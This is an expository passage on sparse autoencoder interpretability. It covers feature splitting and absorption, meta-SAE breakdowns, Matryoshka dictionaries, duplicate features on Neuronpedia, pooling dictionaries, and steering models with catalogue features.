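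### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small at layer 8 to find out what larger dictionaries add. Two of those colleagues, Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges, worked at Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia.

| Features | Average active per token | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
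| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Stitching moves features from one dictionary into another and measures the effect on the reconstruction. These measurements led to a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. A feature from the larger dictionary is "novel" if its similarity to the closest feature in the smaller one is below that threshold, and a "reconstruction" feature otherwise.

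In an earlier post on the method, Bussmann and Leask give the results of adding each of the 1,536 features to the 768-feature dictionary, one at a time:

| | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657 features) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879 features) | 281 | 598 |

The reconstruction improved with 96% of the novel features, which had a cosine below 0.7, and with 32% of the reconstruction features, which had a cosine above it. A low cosine was therefore a reliable sign of new information, while a high cosine was a weaker sign of repetition. Adding all 657 novel features reduced the error by almost 10%. Bussmann and Leask call their choice of threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

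Feature 903, one of the novel features, responds to "make sure". Its closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, responds to words like "suggest" and "note". On text where feature 903 is active, error is 0.59 higher than on other text for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 higher for the larger one, so the smaller dictionary seems to have no good way of representing "make sure".

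These differences probably come from dictionary size rather than retraining. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the features had a counterpart above 0.7, compared with 57% in the earlier comparison. This is strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, and so are not canonical sets of units.

Leask and colleagues swapped reconstruction features instead of adding them. They linked every pair of features with a cosine similarity above the threshold and treated each connected group as a family. They then replaced each family's members in the smaller dictionary with its members from the larger one. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active features. The researchers could move gradually from the 768-feature dictionary to the 12,288-feature one by adding novel features and swapping families.

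Some families had one parent and two children, as splitting predicts. In others, a feature from the larger dictionary matched several from the smaller one, which suggests combination. The colours and shapes are an extreme case. "Blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", so it just passes the threshold for each. Every combined feature therefore has two parents, every original feature has three children, and all fifteen features belong to a single family.

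Bussmann and Leask also built something close to a catalogue without duplicates. They went through the dictionaries from smallest to largest, keeping a feature only if its cosine similarity to every feature already collected was below 0.7, and then retrained the decoder. A pooled dictionary of 40,214 features had a lower error than the original dictionary of 98,304. However, pooled dictionaries have many more features active per token. One with 10,485 features averaged about 110, compared with 44 for the ordinary dictionary of 12,288, so the lower error may not mean that the features are better.

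### What the "Einstein" feature is made of

Leask and colleagues tested whether features are indivisible by training a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It expresses each feature's direction as a sum of a few "meta-features". The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-features and used an average of four for each of the 49,152 features in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries.

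Feature 11329 in that dictionary responds to references to Einstein. Bart, Michael and Patrick, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, list its six meta-features and their strengths:

| Meta-feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
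| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

Their explanation is that a mention of Einstein always implies a scientist, a famous person and a German. Activating a separate feature for each of these would be penalized, so the Einstein feature's direction includes them.

Leask and colleagues checked whether such breakdowns make sense for features in general. They gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked it to choose the feature's own description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 random features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-features also resembled the features of ordinary dictionaries of a similar size. Replacing each meta-feature's direction with its closest match from a small dictionary made the meta-SAE only slightly worse.

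The breakdowns are incomplete, however. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of a typical feature remains unexplained, possibly including whatever is specific to Einstein. Some parts are also odd. The feature for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Bart and colleagues do not claim that meta-features are the model's fundamental units, and expect them to be no more basic than the features of an ordinary dictionary of the same width.

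The Einstein feature also shows that a novel feature can still be divisible. Its closest counterparts in the 3,072-feature dictionary, which include one for science and scientists, have a cosine similarity of only 0.39 with it. It would therefore count as novel under the 0.7 threshold, although much of its direction may be a combination of ideas that the smaller dictionary already has.

### Following "talk" through the hosted dictionaries

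Neuronpedia hosts Joseph Bloom's release *Feature Splitting for GPT2-Small*. Its source names include the width, as in 8-res_fs768-jb and 8-res_fs24576-jb, so each width has its own source set.

These are almost certainly the dictionaries from the stitching experiments. Leask and colleagues say that theirs are on Neuronpedia, but their paper has "Redacted URL" in place of the address. Neuronpedia lists the same number of features, position in the model, training text and excerpt length for 8-res_fs768-jb as the paper and the earlier post give for the smallest dictionary. A reader could confirm the match by checking whether feature 0 responds to "with", as it does in Bussmann and Leask's 768-feature dictionary. The counterpart of that feature in their next dictionary is feature 1290.

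Feature 8326 in the 24,576-feature dictionary responds to the word "talk". If the dictionaries are the same, its Neuronpedia address is gpt2-small/8-res_fs24576-jb/8326. In the dictionary twice as wide, it splits into seven features. Bart and colleagues list six of them, with descriptions of their own. They broke these down with another meta-SAE, trained on all eight dictionaries together:

| Feature | Responds to | Meta-features besides "talking/speaking" |
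|---|---|---|
| 12210 | "talk" | none |
| 37123 | "talk" as a noun | verbs used as nouns; conversations and interviews |
| 23912 | "talk" at the start of a sentence | commands |
| 10563 | "talk" in phrases like "let's talk about" | "let's" and "I want to"; regarding a topic |
| 25593 | "talking" in phrases like "talking point" | verbs used as adjectives; profane language |
| 46174 | "talking" and "chatting" | conversations and interviews |

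The original feature has only the "talking/speaking" meta-feature. Five of the features it splits into add something to this, usually grammatical. Another, feature 12210, seems to be much the same as the original, so the original remains as one of the fragments.

This pattern may partly reflect how Bart and colleagues trained the meta-SAE. Broad features like "talk" recur in several of the eight dictionaries, so the training data contained many similar directions, which favored learning a separate meta-feature for them. That alone could make the parent look simple.

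Neuronpedia's labels would be an unreliable way to find such families. Feature 509 of 8-res_fs12288-jb is labelled "terms related to programming and technical details", but its ten most promoted tokens are all numbers. In the next size up, feature 5403 has a label about the dimensions, materials and prices of artworks, but nine of its ten most promoted tokens on Neuronpedia contain a "#". The labels may still describe what activates these features, but someone tracing a family of number features would not find feature 509 by its label.

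### A feature for S that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues discovered absorption while looking for features that track a word's first letter. In a Gemma Scope dictionary of width 16k for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 appears to respond to tokens that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean it was active on every such token and no others. But it is not active on " short", although the model can spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to "short" in its various forms, is active instead.

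A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations to recognise words starting with S, gives a direction for "starts with S". Feature 1085's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 is about five times as strong, so it adds about as much of that direction as feature 6510 does.

Chanin and colleagues showed by intervention that the model uses this contribution. They prompted the model for the first letter of " short" and set each feature to zero in turn. Zeroing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer, but the effect was no longer significant when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction.

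The sparsity penalty explains why training produces this arrangement. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and each of length 1. The token " short" has the activation $p + c$. Chanin and colleagues describe the degree of absorption with a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

| | "Starts with S" feature | "Short" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder row | $p - \delta c$ | $c$ |
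| Decoder direction | $p$ | $c + \delta p$ |
| Strength on " short" | $1 - \delta$ | 1 |
| Strength on other S words | 1 | 0 |

The reconstruction of " short" is

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The sum of the strengths is $2 - \delta$, so it falls from 2 without absorption to 1 with full absorption. This proof lets the second decoder direction grow longer than 1. If training holds its length at 1, as in the dictionaries described earlier, the "short" feature needs a strength of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the sum falls from 2 to 1.41 instead. Absorption still lowers the loss.

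Chanin and colleagues saw the same result when they trained a dictionary on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature stopped activating when both were present. Absorption was only partial if the general feature varied in strength, or if the specific one sometimes occurred alone. In one such example, the general feature's strength was 1.00 when it occurred alone and 0.22 when both were present.

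### How often absorption happens

To measure absorption in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues follow these steps for each letter:

1. Train a probe for the letter and collect the tokens it classifies correctly.
2. Find the dictionary's main feature for the letter. Include further features, such as the ones for "l" and "L", as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
3. Pick out the tokens on which none of these features is active.
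4. Estimate how much every other feature contributes to the model's answer on those tokens. Count a case of absorption if the most important feature has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next one's.

The absorption rate is the number of cases of absorption divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly. The measure probably undercounts, because it leaves out partial absorption and absorption spread across several features. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, since by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another token.

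Every dictionary tested showed some absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others trained for the study on Qwen and Llama models. Rates were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. Reducing the sparsity was only a partial fix, because features in less sparse dictionaries tended to activate on words with the wrong first letter.

First letters are an unusual test case, chosen because the right answer is always known, but absorption also affects features that track meaning. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own feature. Absorption may also be one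 reason why some features with high-scoring labels are inactive on texts that closely resemble their own examples, a problem described in an earlier section.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues' remedy is the Matryoshka dictionary, named after Russian nesting dolls. The first part of its feature list has to work without the rest, and training applies this rule at several lengths $m$ at once. The loss adds up the errors:

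$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. In their main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the sizes in $M$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" comes later. Without absorption, the smallest dictionary reconstructs " short" as $p$, with an error of 1 for the missing $c$. With full absorption, the "starts with S" feature is inactive, so the reconstruction is zero and the error rises to 2. The later "short" feature cannot reduce this error. This protects a general feature only from features in later groups, so two features among the first 2,048 could still absorb one another.

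Bussmann and colleagues compared these dictionaries with BatchTopK dictionaries, which fix the average number of active features instead of the exact number for each token. Both types had 65,536 features, with an average of 40 active:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka dictionaries were also better at isolating single concepts, and their features were about as easy to label, but they took about 50% longer to train. For a catalogue that people search by concept, they seem worth the extra training time and slightly worse reconstruction, because their general features activate on far more of the cases their labels describe. The results also suggest that sparsity does not make absorption unavoidable.

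*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a later study, shows that the remedy has limits. Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 dictionaries of seven types, including Matryoshka ones. They gave a language model a feature's label and three texts, and asked it to rank the texts by how strongly they activated the feature. Guessing would give the right order 17% of the time. They also ranked features by dominance, a feature's average share of a token's total feature strength.

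In Matryoshka dictionaries, the model was right 61.6% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 66.5% for the least dominant quarter. In BatchTopK dictionaries, it was right 61.5% and 69.9% of the time. The most dominant features were no easier to describe in Matryoshka dictionaries than in BatchTopK ones, so reducing absorption evidently did not solve that problem. This does not contradict the earlier results, because the test measures labels rather than absorption.

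### Near-duplicates inside one dictionary

Zhang and Wang also looked for pairs of features in the same dictionary with a decoder cosine above 0.7. These pairs were most common among the dominant features. In the median dictionary, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many such matches per feature as the average active feature. Anyone who looks up the strongest features on a prompt is therefore especially likely to find near-duplicates.

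Many of these pairs are duplicates only in some respects. Zhang and Wang describe what they call feature sharding, in which two features add nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. In a TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M, feature 41902 responds to "the", and feature 46571 responds to possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder rows only 0.21. In a sample of text, feature 41902 was active on 316 tokens and feature 46571 on 57, with only seven tokens in common.

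To compare their effects, Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model on 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Both raised the score of the token " aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. The two entries match by direction and have similar effects when added, but they fail the activation test. Merging them would hide the difference in context, but a reader who saw them as separate entries could miss how similar their effects are.

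This was a selected example, but the pattern is fairly common. Among pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% were active at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature was active mostly where the other was too.

### Why parents and fragments have no one-to-one links

A catalogue that handled splitting by linking features from one dictionary to the next would need to allow several links per feature. "San Francisco" would need links to eleven features, and "blue square" would need links to two parents. No single fragment has the same coverage as its parent, so a program that kept only the closest match would miss most of the related features.

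The links also depend on how researchers draw them. Bart and colleagues used two methods to link features in the 49,152-feature dictionary. One linked features that shared a meta-feature, and the other linked features that were close to the same feature in the 3,072-feature dictionary. They set the thresholds so that both methods gave the same number of links, but only about 29% of the links were the same.

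Absorption is even harder to record, because the features involved can have very different directions. Feature 1085, the "short" feature, has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, so it would not appear in any list of matches above 0.7. Its label would not show the connection either. The label "starts with S" is too broad for what feature 6510 covers, and "short" omits part of what feature 1085 adds to the model.

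Common words are a good place to look for such gaps when a user checks a label in the live test, because frequent concepts are the most likely to have their own features. If the general feature is inactive on one of these words, the user can then see which features are active there instead.

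## How search, similarity lists and user lists handle duplicates

Neuronpedia does not merge entries, and its feature pages have no field for marking two entries as the same feature. The site has tools for finding related features, but users must decide which ones match. The instructions for adding a dictionary do not include comparing its features with those already on the site. Neuronpedia's *Inference Server* lists twelve kinds of request that a program can send, and none of them merges or links features. The *Introduction* to the current documentation does not mention merging either. In 2024, when the site was moving from neurons to sparse autoencoders, Neuronpedia listed "finding similar features" as possible future work. It now has a panel that does this, mostly within one dictionary.

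### Searching by the meaning of a label

The "Search Explanations" box finds features by what their labels mean. Neuronpedia sends the user's word or phrase to an embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and gets back a list of 256 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search returns the features whose labels have the lists closest to the user's, so "cat" also finds labels containing "feline" or "tabby". The search box on Chanin's release page can cover the whole site, one release, one model or a few chosen sources.

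This is the only search on the site that covers many dictionaries and models at once, so it is the best place to start looking for duplicates. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote nearly the same label, about similarities or comparisons, for features in five of Bloom's GPT-2 Small dictionaries: 0-res-jb/6472, 1-res-jb/1302, 4-res-jb/9005, 5-res-jb/2047 and 8-res-jb/15932. GPT-4o-mini's labels for the same features differ more. The labels at layers 1 and 5 mention the word "similar", while the one at layer 4 is about comparability. A search may therefore return different features from these five depending on which model's labels it matches.

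The search compares the query with features' labels, not the features themselves, so it can't find a feature that has no label, and a feature with a wrong label appears in the wrong results. It can also return features for a different meaning of the word. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues built a tool on top of Neuronpedia's label search, which by default shows only features with a similarity above 0.5. When they looked up "fox" across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, they consistently got features related to Fox News.

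### Searching with a piece of text

In "Search via Inference", the user enters a text and picks a source set. The site runs the text through the model and ranks the features that activate, without using their labels. Neuronpedia's example is a sentence about the novel *Great Expectations*, run through the twelve dictionaries of res-jb, which together have almost 300,000 features. Users can then select tokens to re-sort the features by the sum of their activations on those tokens. With "Great Expectations" selected, the top result is a feature that activates on "Great". Users can also limit the results to certain layers.

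This search is good at finding features that recur from layer to layer, whatever their labels. It misses copies in another team's dictionary because it covers one source set at a time. A user can run the same text through a second source set and compare the results by hand. The user should compare which tokens activate each feature, not how strongly, since dictionaries can use different scales. The comparison also needs more than one sentence, because a feature for the word "Great" and a feature for book titles could both be active on "Great Expectations" and have little else in common.

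The third search lists the strongest features for each token separately. Lin (2025) announced it that April in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*. It works on a single source, such as 20-gemmascope-res-16k, so it can find near-duplicates and fragments only within one dictionary. In Lin's demonstration, which used a text about the Magna Carta, the most frequent feature was active on 14 tokens and had a label about historical references.

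A slider in this tool hides features that are active too often. This removes clutter, such as features that respond to the beginning of any text, but it can also hide a general feature and leave only its fragments. Lin raised the limit and found a general "starts with z" feature in one of Chanin's Matryoshka dictionaries. It was active on all 427 words starting with z that Lin tested from an English Scrabble list. That is strong evidence against absorption for this feature, but Lin reports no test on other words, so it may also be active on words that don't start with z.

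### What the cosine panel compares

Every feature page has a panel called "Top Features by Cosine Similarity", for the features with the closest decoder directions. A line under the title shows which dictionary the panel searches. On the page for feature 498 of 6-res-jb, that dictionary is 6-res-jb, so by default the panel compares the feature with others in its own dictionary. The Gemma Scope pages for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B do the same.

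Some pages do not name a dictionary, including Neuronpedia's page for a feature in one of Chanin's Matryoshka dictionaries, a Gemma Scope 2 page and a page for Gemma-2B. Missing configurations do not explain this, because the page for Chanin's dictionary has a full configuration.

The label "Comparing With" suggests that the panel could search other dictionaries, but the documentation does not list any. Neuronpedia describes the corresponding request on the inference server as returning the closest features "in the same SAE". The request also accepts an arbitrary vector in place of a feature. A vector does not belong to any dictionary, so the user presumably has to name the one to search. If so, a researcher could fetch a feature's vector with another server request and look for its closest matches in a second dictionary for the same hook point. A researcher with both weights files can do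 this without the site.

By default, the panel can find near-duplicates within one dictionary, like the pairs that Zhang and Wang counted, and fragments of the same parent if their directions are close. It misses cases of absorption, where the directions are far apart, and all copies in other dictionaries. For example, Neuronpedia has a feature in 15-llamascope-res-32k labelled "terms related to searching and search results". A dictionary four times as wide for the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B has a feature about problems with search engines, which could be a fragment of the first. But the first feature's panel searches only the narrower dictionary, and the second feature's panel lists no dictionary, so neither page leads to the other.

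Lists of neighbours can also help test labels, as McCann proposed. EleutherAI had suggested a similar test in 2024. A label that fails this kind of test may describe a whole family of split features.

### Maps, user lists and side-by-side comparison

Neuronpedia has also offered maps of dictionaries that show each feature as a dot. The maps are made with UMAP, a method that reduces vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers to two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours together. Clusters of dots are a good place to look for related features, but distances on the map are unreliable. Yan and colleagues give the example of two features about music albums that are nearest neighbours in the original space but not on the map.

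Their alternative groups features into overlapping balls and draws a line between any two balls that share a feature. This keeps more of the original neighbourhoods, but neighbours are still not necessarily duplicates. For example, one ball contained features for sugar, honey and bees.

Another outside project, Concept Explorer, arranges labels in a hierarchy so users can start with broad groups and move to narrower ones. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), who built it, argue that searching and browsing one feature at a time make it hard to discover concepts at scale. A hierarchy like this could put a parent feature near its fragments if the labels are accurate.

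User lists are the closest thing on the site to a record of which features belong together. According to Neuronpedia, anyone can add features to a list and describe the list, and each feature page has a comment section. A researcher could make a list called "copies of the JSON feature" and explain how they tested that the features were copies. But there is no standard way to label a list's members as duplicates, fragments or just interesting, and a list covers only features that somebody has added. The page for feature 498, which is typical, shows "Not in Any Lists" and "No Comments".

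Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) introduced NP-Feature-Compare in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The tool, which Melissa Wessel built, shows two Neuronpedia features side by side and creates a link to the comparison. Their example compares a feature from the base version of Gemma 3 4B with one from the chat version. The tool does not search for matches, so it helps only when a user already has two possible duplicates to compare.

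### Sorting the results of a search for JSON

JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data, often through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A web search of Neuronpedia's feature pages for labels about JSON and APIs returns these entries, among others. The site's own search box may rank them differently.

| Model | Source and index | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5-gemmascope-res-16k/4855 | "references to JSON data handling and web API interactions" |
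| Gemma-2-2B | 9-res-matryoshka-dc/16491 | "the file extension json" |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21-gemmascope-res-16k/1199 | "references to API data retrieval processes" |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12-gemmascope-res-16k/5829 | "programming terminology and data structures related to XML, JSON, and API operations" |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28-gemmascope-res-16k/5542 | "references to APIs, JSON data structures, and exception handling in code" |
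| Gemma-2-27B | 10-gemmascope-res-131k/101912 | "responses with json or status" |
| Pythia-70M | 1-res-sm/25058 | "JSON-like structures and elements related to data organization" |
| Pythia-70M | 4-res-sm/12754 | "structured data formats, especially JSON objects" |

The two Pythia features are the best candidates for duplicates because they come from the same source set and their labels describe almost the same thing. The two Gemma-2-9B features are weaker candidates. One of them, feature 5542, has two other labels on Neuronpedia, "API JSON requests" and "Code, especially API, names, and data formats", which differ greatly in scope.

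The entries "the file extension json" and "responses with json or status" look like fragments of a broader JSON feature. An even narrower entry, which Neuronpedia labels "content-type specifications in JSON format", has a density of only 0.003%. These entries may have related meanings without having split from a single feature. To show that they did split, a researcher would need a smaller dictionary for the same layer, and that dictionary would have to contain the parent feature.

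The feature about API data retrieval shares a topic with the others, but its label doesn't include the word "JSON". A clearer case of shared wording is a feature that Neuronpedia describes as responding to data about artists in search results, "particularly focusing on API response attributes". It has a density of 0.351%, more than 100 times that of the content-type feature, and it most promotes the token "buttonShape".

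No two entries in the table come from the same model and layer, so this search has not produced a confirmed duplicate. But a search for "source" finds both feature 498 of 6-res-jb, about the source or origin of information, and feature 13279 of 6-res_scefr-ajt, labelled "online sources and references". Both dictionaries read the residual stream of GPT-2 Small just before block 6, so their directions can be compared directly.

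A researcher could calculate the cosine between the two features' vectors, then run the same sentences through both features, including ones with "according to sources", "the source of the river" and a mention of a website. If the cosine is at least 0.7 and the features activate on the same tokens, they are duplicates under those two tests. If feature 13279 activates only on the website sentence, it is more likely to be a fragment, which would be unsurprising in a dictionary with 46,080 features rather than 24,576.

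The same search also finds a Gemma-2-2B feature labelled "references to data sources or origins". Its meaning is similar, but its direction can't be compared because it belongs to a different model. Another result, from Gemma-2-27B, is a feature for the word "source" in computer code, such as SOURCE_DIR, and has only that word in common.

### Pooling many dictionaries into one

A catalogue without duplicates would have to do this sorting automatically. Bussmann and Leask's pooled dictionary, described in the previous section, combined dictionaries of different sizes. Gerasimov and colleagues instead combined the GPT-2 dictionaries from their retraining experiment, which were all the same size. The procedure had four steps:

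1. Go through the features of all the dictionaries in order. Add a feature with direction $e$ to the pool $U$ only if it is not too close to anything already there:

$$\max_{u \in U} \cos(e, u) < 0.7$$

2. For each feature in the pool, work out the share of the dictionaries in which a match appears.
3. Keep the 16,384 features with the highest shares, the same number as in one of the original dictionaries.
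4. Train the new dictionary briefly, on about two million tokens. Each original dictionary had a billion.

For comparison, they built one dictionary from the features that recurred least and another from a random selection of the pool. After the brief training, the dictionary of recurring features explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The random selection did about as well or slightly worse. The dictionary of rarely recurring features did worse than one trained from random weights for the same two million tokens.

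The procedure selected mostly features that recurred often, even when it pooled only four of the 96 dictionaries. The share of unstable features fell as the pool grew.

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared the pooled dictionary with an ordinary one on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for dictionaries. Higher scores are better:

| Test | What it measures | Ordinary | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a single feature detects a known concept | 0.656 | 0.673 |
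| Automatic interpretation | How well labels predict when features are active | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious correlation removal | How well removing 20 features removes an unwanted association | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | How well removing 20 features affects one concept and spares others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The pooled dictionary was slightly better at detecting and describing concepts and slightly worse at changing them. That would be a reasonable tradeoff for a site that people mainly use to look things up.

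### Why the same method would be harder on Neuronpedia

All 96 dictionaries in the experiment shared the same model, layer, width, method and training data, while Neuronpedia would need a separate pool of dictionaries for each hook point of each model, and those in a pool would often differ in width and method. A feature might then fail to recur because the other dictionaries were too small to include it.

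The order of the dictionaries also affects the number of features. In the earlier example, B matches both A and C, but A and C do not match each other. The pool has one feature if B comes first and two if A comes first. On Neuronpedia, the number of entries would depend on who uploaded first.

The rule also compares only decoder directions, so it would keep just one of Zhang and Wang's features for "the" and for possessives. But it would keep both a general feature and a specific feature that has absorbed part of it, without linking them.

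Choosing the features that recur most is a separate decision from removing copies. It discards features that only one or two dictionaries found, including some with good labels. Users of a large catalogue may be looking for those rare features.

The last step, retraining, changes the features' directions, so they no longer exactly match any in the original files. The new dictionary would therefore need its own identifiers, example texts and labels, plus a record of which original entries each feature came from. In practice, it would be a useful additional dictionary on the site.

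### Merging entries or linking them

The main argument for merging duplicates is that it would save effort. A search for JSON would return fewer near-copies, and people could check a label once instead of once per dictionary. A merged entry could also show how many dictionaries had learned the feature independently, which the current pages don't.

Replacing the original entries with a merged one would destroy information that researchers need, such as the exact vector behind a published steering result. The entries' statistics could also conflict. Neuronpedia used 24,576 excerpts for feature 498 and 12,288 for feature 13279, so it would have to choose one density for a merged page or explain both.

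Merging would also interfere with one of the site's original purposes. In 2024 Neuronpedia said it wanted to help researchers find the best dictionaries and identify their strengths and weaknesses. To do that, researchers need to see that one dictionary has a single feature where another has eleven. Research on feature splitting and stability also depends on the entries that merging would remove.

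Links between entries would bring most of the benefits without these drawbacks. Each link could record the two features, the test, the result and the versions of the weights. A pair could have a link for similar directions but not for similar activations, and a parent could have links to many fragments. The search page could then group linked results and let users expand the group. If a later study found that 0.7 was a bad threshold, the site could recalculate the links without changing any identifiers.

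Comparing every feature in 6-res-jb with every feature in 6-res_scefr-ajt requires about 1.13 billion cosine similarities, which a modern GPU can compute in seconds. Testing activations takes longer because the model has to process text, but only pairs that pass the cosine test need it. Outsiders could build a set of links between matching features from Neuronpedia's data and add it to their own copy of the site's open-source code.

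## Steering a model with a catalogue feature

Users can test what a feature does by steering a model with it and comparing the result with the normal output. The best-known example is Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demo in which Anthropic amplified one feature until its model kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge or answered as if it were the bridge. Neuronpedia lets users run the same kind of experiment on open models. The interpretability company Goodfire had a similar service but has deprecated its demo and API, according to a February 2026 update to its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*.

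### What the site adds to the activations

According to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the user picks a model and a feature, either by searching labels or by entering a source and index, and sets a strength with a slider. The default and steered models then reply side by side. With the default method, the server changes the activation $h$ at the feature's layer to

$$h' = h + m\,s\,d$$

where $d$ is the feature's decoder direction, $s$ is its strength and $m$ is a multiplier that applies to every feature the user has selected. The documentation's example steers Gemma-2-2B with gemma-2-2b/20-gemmascope-res-16k/3124 at a strength of 38.5 and a multiplier of 4, so the server adds 154 times the vector. If the vector has length 1, the push has length 154.

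The site has two other methods. Writing $u$ for the direction scaled to length 1 and leaving out the multiplier, the three are:

| Method | New activation | Strength that changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Additive | $h + s\,d$ | 0 |
| Orthogonal Decomp | $h - (h \cdot u)\,u + s\,(h \cdot u)\,u$ | 1 |
| Projection Cap | $h - \max(0,\; h \cdot u - s)\,u$ | any value above $h \cdot u$ |

Researchers often use a fourth method, clamping, which sets the feature's own strength to a fixed value $\alpha$ and leaves the rest of the activation alone. If the feature's strength was $f(h)$, this amounts to

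$$h' = h + (\alpha - f(h))\,d$$

If a feature is already active at 3, adding 8 brings its contribution to 11, while clamping it at 8 adds only 5.

The choice between the default method and clamping matters most when removing a feature. Neuronpedia describes a negative strength as removing the feature, but the default method subtracts the same amount whether or not the feature was active. Where the feature was inactive, this pushes the activation in the direction opposite to the feature's. Clamping the feature to zero subtracts only what it had contributed.

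### Why a strength does not carry over

In a Hugging Face article, dlouapre tried to recreate the Golden Gate demo with the Eiffel Tower and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A search on Neuronpedia found one clear Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15, number 21576. On the prompt "Who are you?", a strength of 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure, and a strength of 11 produced repetitive gibberish. But when the prompt asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 made the model clearly mention the tower.

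In a sweep over 50 prompts, the best steering strength was about half the typical length of an activation vector at that layer, or twice the feature's highest recorded activation. In this model, the typical length roughly equals the layer number, so a strength of 8 is about half the typical length at layer 15 but exceeds it at layer 7.

Suitable steering strengths differ widely between models. Almost any strength above 20 broke the Llama model, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried values from 100 to 575 on Gemma-2-9B-IT and chose one for each feature. The suitable strength also depends on the length of the decoder direction, as in the earlier example of a rescaled feature.

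Researchers have found partial remedies. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) sets the steering strength as a multiple of the strongest feature activation on the prompt. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) compares methods at strengths that shift the model's output probabilities by the same amount, which is fairer than comparing them at the same numerical strength.

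A strength can also be right for the first few tokens and too high for the rest. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that constant steering made a Gemma model repeat "Since Since Since", and let the strength decay instead:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha \left(\frac{1}{1 + \omega t}\right)^k$$

$t$ is the number of tokens written so far. With $\alpha$ = 400, $\omega$ = 0.5 and $k$ = 3, the strength falls to 50 after two tokens and to about 3 after eight.

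### Adding and removing duplicates

The site allows several features at once, so a user might select two that are near-copies. For two directions $a$ and $b$ of length 1, the combined push has length

$$\lVert a + b \rVert = \sqrt{2 + 2\cos(a, b)}$$

Two feature directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold for a match, add up to a vector of length 1.84. Adding both features at strength 8 therefore gives a steering vector of length 14.8. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, 11 was too much for one of the prompts. To keep the length at 8, the user would have to lower both strengths to about 4.3, and the combined direction would still be 23 degrees from each feature.

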